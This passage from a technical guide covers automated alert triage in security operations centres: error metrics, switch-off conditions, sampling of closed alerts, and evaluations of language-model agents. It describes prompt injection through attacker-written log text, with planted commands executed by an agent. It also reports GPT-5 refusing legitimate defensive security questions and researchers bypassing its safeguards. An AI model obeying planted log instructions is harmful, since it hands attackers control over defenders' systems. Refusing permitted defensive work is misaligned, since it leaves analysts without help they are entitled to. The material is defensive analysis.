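The reversal rate is the share of actions that staff undo because the verdict was wrong. Releasing an infected machine after staff have cleaned it doesn't count. Actions that nobody reviewed need their own category, because otherwise mistaken actions that expire automatically won't show up as mistakes in the statistics.

Suppose the playbook isolates 180 machines in its first full month. Analysts confirm 120 isolations and reverse 30 as wrong, and the other 30 expire without review. The reversal rate is 17% of all isolations, or 20% of those reviewed. If every unreviewed isolation was also wrong, the true error rate would be 33%. A SOC that reported only the 17% would be choosing the most favorable figure. It should review a random sample of both the unreviewed and the confirmed isolations, since an analyst can confirm a wrong verdict.

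Time to reversal should run from the isolation until the user can work again, because a console may show a machine as released while the connection is still down. The SOC should record the time taken to notice the mistake separately from the time taken to repair it, because better notices to users shorten the wait before someone notices, while practice and better tools shorten the repair. It should also report a separate figure for the slowest tenth of reversals, because the median alone hides the worst cases. Microsoft provides a searchable table of attack disruption's automatic actions, which can supply the start times, but the SOC has to add its own judgement of whether each action was right.

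### When to switch the playbook off

The conditions for switching off should be in writing before the playbook goes live, because in the middle of an incident its owner will be tempted to wait for one more data point. For the workstation playbook, reasonable conditions are:

- The playbook isolates a machine on the protected list, even once.
- Analysts find more than two wrong isolations in a day.
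- A release fails and staff can't explain why.
- The action log or the shared counter stops working.
- A calibration check fails.

Any analyst on shift should be able to switch the playbook off without asking, but switching it back on should require its owner and an explanation of the fault. Switching it off must also cancel commands waiting for offline machines, but it shouldn't release machines already in isolation, since some may be infected.

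Commercial products may not have such a switch. For example, a customer has to open a support case to opt out of Microsoft's attack disruption altogether. An administrator can directly set a device group to "no automated response", which is probably the better emergency measure. The SOC should test this setting before an emergency.

While the playbook is off, its alerts go to analysts, and it can continue in shadow mode so that the SOC can count the attacks it would have contained. The owner should have a deadline, perhaps one working day, to repair it or arrange night cover. Darktrace, which sells automatic response software, describes a customer whose system required human confirmation when XorDDoS malware arrived in the early hours of the morning. Probably nobody was there to confirm the response, and the infection succeeded. Darktrace has a commercial interest in telling that story, but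 a playbook that somebody switched off and forgot would leave its owner similarly exposed.

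## Letting the model close alerts and checking what it closed

When a playbook wrongly closes an alert, an attack can continue unnoticed. Closure still looks like the mildest action a SOC could automate, because it changes nothing on any machine. Suppose the classifier scores the accountant's 02:10 login at 0.002 and the playbook closes the alert as benign. If someone stole her password, the intruder keeps reading her email. She notices nothing on Monday, so nobody has a reason to complain, whereas an employee whose computer is wrongly isolated soon calls the help desk.

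A wrong closure is among the severe actions by the four questions used earlier to grade them. The harm is whatever the intruder does next, and nobody can predict how many systems that will involve. Reopening the alert takes one click but doesn't recover stolen files. Asking a person first takes only an analyst's time, but thousands of alerts a day require a lot of it. An isolation can expire after four hours, but a closed alert doesn't reopen on its own. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that it may get no further review.

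Changes to detection rules offer some evidence of how long decisions to suppress alerts last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules, to track exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert in some harmless situation, such as a backup program reading a disk. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran argue that exclusions persist because adding one solves somebody's immediate problem, but nobody has the job of removing it. The same explanation could apply to closed alerts, which nobody has the job of reopening, although the figures don't describe any particular SOC because companies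 that use these rules may edit their own copies.

### How an unread closure becomes a training label

Unlike an exclusion, which stays as its author wrote it, a model that learns from its own closures can become more confident with every retraining.

Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts a month about logins from new devices. In January, analysts read all of them and find two attacks, a rate of 0.2%. The earlier cost calculation for a workstation favoured closing alerts even at 0.3%, so the SOC lets the playbook close these. In February there are two more attacks, but the playbook closes every alert and the case system records all 1,000 as benign. The next model trains on both months and learns a rate of two in 2,000, or 0.1%. By the end of June, the recorded rate is 0.03%. In July, a criminal group starts using stolen passwords, and 50 of the alerts are real. A rate of 5% would justify reading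 every alert, but the playbook closes them all as benign, so the recorded rate falls again.

The SOC's own reports would look excellent throughout, because a model tested against labels from its own closures never appears to have closed an attack. Closing these alerts in February was defensible given the January figures, but the mistake was recording them as benign when nobody had reviewed them.

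*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system used at Sophos, a security company whose analysts watch other companies' systems. AACT estimates the chance that an analyst would open an investigation into an alert, and closes the alert if that chance is low enough. It bases much of this estimate on the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month. Before retraining, the team removes the alerts that AACT closed, so that the model isn't trained on its own decisions. It removed about 729,000 of the 1.2 million alerts in one six-month set.

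Removing them creates two smaller problems. Analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining alerts, compared with 13% of the full set, so a model trained only on the remaining alerts would tend to score ordinary ones too high. Also, when AACT has no history for a kind of alert, it sets the investigation rate to zero, the same value it gives a kind that analysts always dismiss. So if the system closed every alert of one kind and nobody read any, that kind would soon look harmless, even though no false label had entered the data.

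Sophos also sends analysts a sample of the different kinds of alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, which helps with both problems. A SOC that reviews one in 30 of these alerts can count each resulting label 30 times in training, so that the mix of alerts matches the mix the model will receive in use.

To keep unread closures out of the training labels, a SOC has to record the model's verdict and the person's verdict in separate fields, and leave the person's field empty if nobody has read the alert. Only alerts with a person's verdict should enter the training data or the counts of past outcomes. If an analyst closes 3,000 alerts after reading five, only those five should get a person's verdict. If an investigation later uncovers an attack, the SOC should correct the label of every alert that was part of it.

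People's labels can be wrong too. Turcotte and colleagues report two security incidents that AACT missed entirely, and trace both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. They think attackers are unlikely to mislead the system deliberately, because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts dismiss. That argument doesn't hold in a SOC that stores alerts as benign when the model closed them and no analyst read them, because the attacker then has to fool only the model.

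### Whether anyone should read the benign verdicts

Microsoft's phishing agent already closes the emails it classifies as benign, and Bono supports leaving them unread. Bono argues that analysts who see a benign verdict usually agree with it, and do so 46% of the time when it is wrong, so their review catches too few errors to justify the time it takes.

But the unread emails include real attacks. Bono mentions that the agent's recall was about 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. At the rate in the trial's original sample, about 118 of 1,000 reported emails would be malicious, and the agent would close about 24 of those. If the system then tells the employee who reported one of them that it was safe, the employee may click on it as a result.

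Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, reports that the security vendor Secure.com wants people to review low-severity alerts that software has closed, partly because a minor event may be the first step of a larger attack. Its product builder, Yasir Zahid, describes a false negative as a "silent" alert. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, argues from the breach of the phone-software company 3CX that buyers should test AI agents before letting them close alerts.

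Reviewing every closure is impractical for most teams. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its playbook closes 9,000, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 1,500 hours a day, which would require about 188 analysts working eight-hour shifts, or about 38 if each review took two minutes.

Bono's argument is weaker if reviewers can't see the model's verdict, because analysts in the trial who couldn't see it missed far fewer attacks. But reviewing every closure would still be impractical, since the same analysts wrongly called 35% of ordinary benign emails malicious. At that rate, reviewing 9,000 benign closures a day would produce 3,150 false alarms.

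For most closures, it is better to have analysts review a random sample without seeing the model's verdict. The sampled alerts should go unmarked into the ordinary queue with the alerts the model left open. If they arrived in a separate folder, analysts would know the model had judged them benign. Reading 300 of 9,000 closures catches only about one in 30 of the attacks the model missed, so the sample mainly measures the model's errors and does little to stop individual attacks. Where a single miss could be disastrous, as with alerts about domain controllers, the playbook shouldn't close the alerts.

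### Miss rates from deployments and test networks

Published miss rates are hard to compare because some give the share of attacks that the system closed and others give the share of closed alerts that were attacks. In the first section's table, the classifier missed 1 of 10 attacks, or 10%, but only 1 of its 98,991 benign verdicts was wrong, or 0.001%. A vendor can truthfully quote a low rate of the second kind for a model that misses most attacks.

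Measurements from working SOCs are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found evidence from production or field use in only a small subset of the 87 core studies they reviewed. They recommend that studies of filters report how much the queue shrinks at a fixed false-negative rate and how performance degrades over time.

One of the few figures from live use comes from Sophos, where AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues calculated this rate from the sampled closures that analysts judged, so an attack that the analyst also dismissed counts as a correct closure. Sophos's interface normally displays the model's score beside an alert. If it did so for the sampled alerts, the score may have influenced the analysts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the closures were correct.

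It is also unclear what the 1.36% is a share of. If it is a share of closures, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts in six months. If it is a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, and these were as common as in the full set of 1.2 million alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700. Either number could fit the statement that each customer had fewer than one wrong closure a week, depending on how many customers there were. In all but two cases, the attack behind a missed alert also set off other alerts that AACT kept, which means far fewer attacks than alerts went unnoticed. But somebody had to report those two incidents afterwards, so the count leaves out any attack that nobody discovered.

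Apart from Sophos's replay of its own past alerts, the other measurements below come from the Austrian Institute of Technology's recordings of simulated company networks. The researchers know which alerts belong to attacks because the institute scripted the attacks.

| System and setting | Source of truth | Alerts closed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AACT, live at Sophos | Analysts' verdicts on sampled closures | 61% | 1.36%, denominator unclear |
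| AACT, replay of Sophos alerts | Whether an analyst had opened an investigation | 34% | 1.5% |
| AACT, simulated networks | Scripted attacks | 95% | 9.0% |
| AIDA, one simulated network | Scripted attacks | 82% | 3.1% |
| Transformer model, six simulated networks | Scripted attacks | About 75% | 94% of alert groups |

AIDA, a language-model system built by Tsegai and colleagues, missed about 7 of 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. As a share of the roughly 1,018 alerts it closed, those misses were only 0.7%, so 99.3% of its closures were right. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning and only two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA could have missed both of those two and still had a 3.1% miss rate.

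The transformer in the last row comes from *CT0* (2026). It had to select about a quarter of the alert groups for review, based on their signatures and rough counts. It selected only 6% of the groups linked to attacks, so a SOC that let it close every other group would have closed the remaining 94%. A random selection would have kept about a quarter of the attack-linked groups, and prioritizing by counts alone kept 42%.

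How a study counts the alerts a model leaves unscored can affect the result as much as the model does. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCASE, an earlier system that gives no score when an alert doesn't closely match what it has seen. DeepCASE missed 33% of attack alerts when unscored alerts were counted as misses, and about 7% when they were excluded. In a real SOC, the unscored alerts would presumably go to an analyst.

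A miss rate from Sophos or a simulated network doesn't transfer to another company, so each SOC has to measure its own.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose analysts review 300 of the 9,000 closures, chosen at random, and find no attacks. If the true share of wrong closures is $m$, the chance of drawing $n$ closures without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

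$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 300$, $m$ is about 1%, which would be 90 missed attack alerts a day.

| Closures reviewed, no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed per day among 9,000 | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 5,000 hours |

The last row would take one full-time analyst well over two years, and the count has to start again whenever the model changes substantially.

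When attacks are rare, even 30,000 clean samples barely distinguish a good model from no triage at all. At the first section's base rate of 0.01%, the SOC's 10,000 daily alerts contain one attack alert. A playbook that closed all 10,000 would have a miss rate of one in 10,000, which is the same limit that the 30,000 samples establish.

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result further. If they recognise 83% of attacks, as the analysts without a verdict did in Microsoft's trial, the limit from 300 clean samples rises from 1% to 1.2%. If they can see the verdict and recognise only 54%, it rises to 1.8%. Reviewers also mistake benign alerts for attacks. At the trial's rate for ordinary benign emails, 300 benign closures would produce about 105 apparent misses. In the experiment with 13 structured checks, analysts were wrong on about 5% of alerts that didn't need escalation, which would produce 15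 apparent misses. A second analyst therefore has to investigate each apparent miss properly before it counts towards the miss rate.

Sampling works much better on common errors. Suppose a model update makes the playbook wrongly close a family of attack alerts, amounting to 2% of closures, or 180 a day. If analysts read 30 random closures a day, which takes five hours, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong closures within five days. Because a model repeats its errors, the SOC should respond to one confirmed miss by reopening every similar closure, including those outside the sample.

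The SOC can also sample some kinds of alert more heavily. If 100 of the 9,000 closures concern administrators' accounts, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three of them. The SOC could instead take 60 from that group and 240 from the rest, but it then has to weight the results by group size. Suppose it finds three misses among the 60 and none among the 240. Without weighting, that is 3 in 300, which implies 90 missed alerts a day. With weighting, the estimate is 5% of 100 alerts, or five a day. Sophos also over-samples rare kinds of alert, but Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they weighted the 1.36%.

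### Finding the attacks that a sample misses

A SOC can measure the share of attacks the model closes by having a test team carry out harmless versions of real attacks, such as logging in from abroad with a test account's "stolen" password, and checking whether the playbook closes the alerts. If it closes none of 300 planted attack alerts, it probably misses at most about 1% of attacks like these. If it closes 10 of 100, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. By contrast, reviewing 300 closed alerts and finding them all harmless sets almost no limit on the share of attacks missed. The ranges for planted attacks assume that the tests are independent, so 300 copies of one login provide little more evidence than a single copy.

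The results apply only to the kinds of attack the team thought of. The team should report each stage of an attack separately so that one stage doesn't dominate the results. In the simulated network, scanning supplied nearly all the attack alerts. The team should also keep planted alerts out of the training data, or the model may learn to recognise the test account.

Threat hunting can find attacks that set off no alert. An analyst guesses what an intruder would do and searches the logs for it. Someone who has stolen the accountant's password might set up a rule that forwards her email to an outside address. A search for new forwarding rules could find it on Monday, even though the playbook closed the login alert on Saturday. Hunting doesn't produce a miss rate, because nobody knows how many intruders the hunters missed, but each intruder found gives the SOC a real missed attack to learn from.

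The SOC can also work backwards from known breaches. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) used incident reports from two large customers of a SOC, together with 30 million alerts from 11 months, to identify which detection rules had contributed to finding incidents. The SOC can test closures the same way by listing every alert related to each breach, marking those the playbook closed, and noting how much earlier somebody could have acted on them.

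Breaches discovered through alerts the model kept will make it look better than it is. The most informative breaches are those discovered another way, such as through a ransom note, a customer's complaint or a call from the police, which may come months later. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, so a SOC that deletes closed alerts after 90 days would often have lost the earliest relevant ones by the time it learned of the intrusion.

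## When a language model gives the verdict or chooses the action

So far, a classifier has produced the score and an engineer has written the playbook's branches in advance. A language model can take over either job. It could read the alert about the accountant's 02:10 login as text, search her recent activity, choose another search based on the results, and write a verdict with its reasons. Developers use the term "agent" for a language model that works in this kind of loop with access to other software. An agent might also check whether she had booked leave that week, even if no engineer had added that step.

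### The same alert, 100 times

A classifier normally gives the same input the same score, and a SOC can calibrate that score against past alerts. When a language model outputs a confidence of 0.9, the number is part of the generated text, and answers with that number may not be correct nine times out of ten. The SOC can still measure how often they are correct, but it has to measure again whenever anyone changes the model or its instructions.

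The verdict itself can also change between runs. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four language models a vague alert about a web server and 30 minutes of logs. One set of logs contained an attack that included password guessing, and the other contained only normal activity. Each model received a summary of the logs, chose up to four ready-made searches, could write one of its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. It then gave a verdict or asked for one more round. Each model investigated each set 100 times:

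| Model | Logs | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | Attack | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Normal | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Attack | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Normal | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | Attack | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 30B | Normal | 1 | 85 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Attack | 81 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Normal | 0 | 52 | 48 |

A playbook that closed alerts on Qwen's benign verdicts would have closed this real attack in three of 100 runs. GPT-5-mini never gave a wrong verdict, but it would have left every harmless alert for an analyst. All 100 runs concern one attack, so they measure how much the answers vary but reveal little about accuracy on other attacks.

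For comparison, the models also gave verdicts from the alert and the log summary alone, without investigating. None of them recognised the attack in any run. According to the paper's text, they all called it benign, but its table shows that only Gemma always did, while GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain". Gemma gave the same wrong answer 100 times, so a SOC can't treat agreement between repeated runs as proof that a verdict is right.

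Settings meant to make a model's output repeatable don't fully work either. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used such settings and ran two models three times on each task. The results still varied, because the models chose different commands for similar questions and one wrong command could change everything that followed.

### Searches that return nothing

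An empty search result may mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, or that the logs never arrived.

Tsegai and colleagues, whose AIDA system is described in the previous section, first tested five simpler ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each run started from one of 1,247 alerts, and the agent had to find the evidence itself. The best approach, which ran at most three searches before answering, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

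Searches that returned no records were a large part of the problem. One approach, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without finding a record, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole collection, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

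More computation didn't help. One approach ran three investigations and took a majority vote. It used more than five times as much text as the best approach and missed 54.2% of attack alerts. In two other approaches, the agent reviewed its own decisions. It changed 79 decisions from right to wrong out of 95 changes in one, and 132 out of 157 in the other. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for approval by a person.

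AIDA divides the work among several agents. One plans the searches and must propose a verdict, a second runs the searches, and a third looks for contradictions or missing evidence without seeing the planner's private reasoning. A judge then decides the verdict or orders another round. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that it is benign, or a sufficiently complete investigation. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones.

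This arrangement produced the 3.1% miss rate given earlier, with about 12 false alarms among the 230 alerts it passed to analysts. But Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying how the simpler agents failed on the same 1,247 alerts, so its miss rate may be higher on a different network.

### Accuracy on alerts and on whole incidents

Jajodia and colleagues report much better triage. Their agent correctly classified 132 of 135 network alerts when running on GPT-5, 127 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 93 on the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

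These agents mostly used newer models than the ones Tsegai and colleagues tested, and they also had an easier task. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent didn't have to work out which machine or period to search. The researchers had also separated benign from malicious traffic when preparing the recordings, whereas the two are mixed on a real network.

GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attacks, so its actual miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. It raised no false alarms on 80 benign alerts, but its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 4%. The classifier in the first section had a false-positive rate of 1%, and more than 99% of its malicious verdicts were wrong. Therefore, 98% accuracy on a collection where 41% of alerts are attacks doesn't justify isolating computers automatically.

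The same study asked 11 models 229 questions about 25 whole incidents, such as which address the attacker used and what the malware did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents, though it averaged about 82% correct per incident. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in 5 incidents and averaged 81%. Both models rarely gave up on a question. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% of questions and answered 15% wrongly, so a playbook that intervenes only when the model gives up would catch few of its errors.

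GPT-5 also flagged some of these defensive questions as breaches of its usage policy, and the researchers had to bypass its safeguards to finish the tests. A SOC shouldn't bypass safeguards in live work, so its playbook needs a defined step for when the model refuses, such as sending the alert to an analyst.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares a language model directly with fixed rules, but on only six artificial alerts. The model's recall was 1.0 and the rules' was 0.75, because the rules missed one attack. The survey concludes from this single miss that language models can reduce missed detections.

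Most of the models in these evaluations are out of date. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. Newer versions have also superseded GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3. Their successors would probably score higher, since GPT-5 scored 81% on incident questions where GPT-4o averaged 58%. Higher scores would not show that they also handle missing logs better. A SOC can test this by deleting the relevant records from a known attack and running the agent again.

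### Text that the attacker wrote

An attacker can choose the username typed into a login form, the name of a file or the subject of an email, and these can all end up in a log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that once a language model reads those logs, the attacker controls part of its input. The model may then follow a sentence in the log as an instruction instead of treating it as evidence, which researchers call prompt injection.

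Text written by an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong score, but it can also make an agent that runs commands carry out the attacker's own. *LogJack* (2026) tested this by planting commands in cloud logs that agents read to diagnose faults. When it had permission to act, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B executed the planted commands word for word in 86.2% of trials. Input filters, including products from the major cloud providers, didn't reliably detect the planted text.

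Llama 3.3 is an older model, and these agents were repairing software, not triaging alerts, so the 86.2% rate doesn't apply to a SOC. A much lower rate would still be a problem, because an attacker can try many times. Restricting what the agent can do is safer than relying on it to recognise every hostile sentence.

### Elastic's queries and agents

Elastic's own security team triages tens of thousands of alerts a month, and it uses language models only where fixed queries don't settle the matter. Its process works like this:

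1. An engineer who writes a detection rule tags it with the checks that suit its usual false positives.
2. When the rule raises an alert, a fixed workflow runs those checks. For an alert about a network address, it can run up to 16 queries to see whether the address belongs to the company. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert.
3. For the remaining alerts, the workflow collects information from more than 20 sources, including the user's recent logins, other alerts from the past 72 hours and the outcomes of similar cases.
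4. An agent reads this material and labels the alert a true or false positive, with high or low confidence. If the answer is a high-confidence false positive, the workflow closes the alert.
5. Otherwise, specialised agents investigate, and a final agent writes the verdict into a case for an analyst.

The queries in step 2 close an alert only when they find something, so a missing log leaves it open. This avoids the error Tsegai and colleagues found in their agents. But fixed queries can also be wrong. One that Elastic published closes an alert if the same address had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours, without checking that the login belonged to the same user. An intruder using an infected laptop in the Leeds office could share an address with dozens of employees who had logged in normally, so the query could close the alert. An engineer can spot this mistake by reading a few lines of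 code and fix it for every later alert by adding a condition.

Step 4 is harder to check because "high" is the agent's own description of its confidence. With only two levels, the SOC can't raise the threshold when too many closures turn out wrong, so it would have to rewrite the instructions or change the model.

Elastic says the process cuts a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes, and that closures by the agent in step 4 typically take less than a minute. Those are large savings for a team with that many alerts. But the figures only measure speed, so a team copying the design would still need to sample the closed alerts to learn how many were attacks.

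### A rule engine with the model as adviser

In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the language model much less authority. They built their system for schools and universities, where many people may share one network address, so blocking it by mistake can cut off a whole class.

A rule engine sets each alert's severity and playbook from its category and frequency, before the model sees it. The system also checks whether the address is on a protected list. What happens next depends on the severity:

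- For a high-risk alert, the system can block the address immediately if its policy allows. The model writes an analysis afterwards.
- For a medium-risk alert, the model prepares advice, and an administrator approves or refuses the action.
- A low-risk alert goes on a watch list, and repeated activity can raise its severity.

Only a separate response engine can change the firewall. It checks the protected list again just before acting, sets a time limit on the block and can undo it. Other software checks the model's text and replaces unsupported statements with information from the rules or a stored reference. If the model fails, the system uses the stored reference alone.

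The system records the administrator's approval separately from the result of the action, because an approved block can still fail. If the system crashes while adding a firewall rule, it checks whether the rule exists after restarting. If it can't confirm that it does, it leaves the case to a person, since repeating the command might create a duplicate.

In tests with simulated alerts, the rule engine chose the expected severity and playbook in all 30 cases. This shows only that the software followed its table, which could itself be wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and didn't measure how often the system would block a legitimate user.

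Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the model was worth including, running ten artificial cases three times each. The rules and stored reference alone produced a valid analysis in all 30 runs. With the model added, only 18 of 30 were valid, the checking software had to intervene in every run, and each analysis took about 38 seconds longer. The test favoured the rules because every case belonged to a category they already covered. The model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, was also very small and has newer successors. The researchers therefore recommend the rules as the default and suggest that a model may still help with unfamiliar alerts.

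### Judgement where the playbook has no branch

Vendors claim the greatest advantage on unfamiliar alerts. SentinelOne says in an announcement carried by Help Net Security that fixed playbooks "break the moment reality diverges from the script", whereas its agent chooses the next step based on what the investigation found. The company also says the agent investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in one weekend, each within minutes.

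The argument is reasonable, but the evaluations above don't test it. An engineer can't foresee every situation, and an alert that arrives at 02:10 on Saturday may otherwise wait until Monday. However, none of the evaluations compares an agent with a well-maintained playbook on a realistic set of cases that the playbook's author didn't anticipate.

Practitioners' experience gives some reason for doubt. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Sixty-three per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. One common complaint was that AI had trouble recognising new threats, which is nearly the opposite of the vendors' claim. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened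 more than 20 times.

The survey covers all kinds of AI tools, so we can't attribute all of these failures to agents. The share of organisations actively using AI for security also rose from 50% to 78%, so more teams had a chance to see it fail. The number of failures also has to be compared with how often a team used the tool, since 20 bad answers would be a terrible record over 100 uses but a good one over 100,000. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures.

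The share of respondents who were confident in AI without human review was 49% for classifying threats, 37% for responding to incidents and only 30% for confirming that a threat was real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises people to learn how a particular tool fails and to check it "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". Many teams lack the measurements to do this. Forty-five per cent track the time or money that AI saves, but only 25% track recall, so a team can record large savings while its agent closes alerts about real attacks.

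### Finding the component that can act

A reviewer can judge a design like these by finding the component that can execute an action and checking whether the limits on that component still hold when the model is wrong. A useful test is to suppose that the attacker wrote the model's answer and follow that answer through the system.

In Elastic's process, the alert closes if the agent answers "false positive" with high confidence. The workflow sends the command, but the agent has in effect made the decision, and no later step has to agree. In the system built by Huynh and colleagues, no answer from the language model can change the firewall, the severity or the playbook. A wrong answer can still reach an administrator deciding on a medium-risk alert, and Microsoft's phishing trial showed that a wrong benign verdict can strongly influence a professional.

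SentinelOne's customers should ask what enforces the limits they set for its agent. If a limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it, especially after reading text from an attacker. Limits enforced by other software, such as withheld permissions, a list of protected assets or an hourly cap on actions, apply whatever the model writes. Customers can test this before going live by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always return the most harmful answer, and recording which actions still go through.
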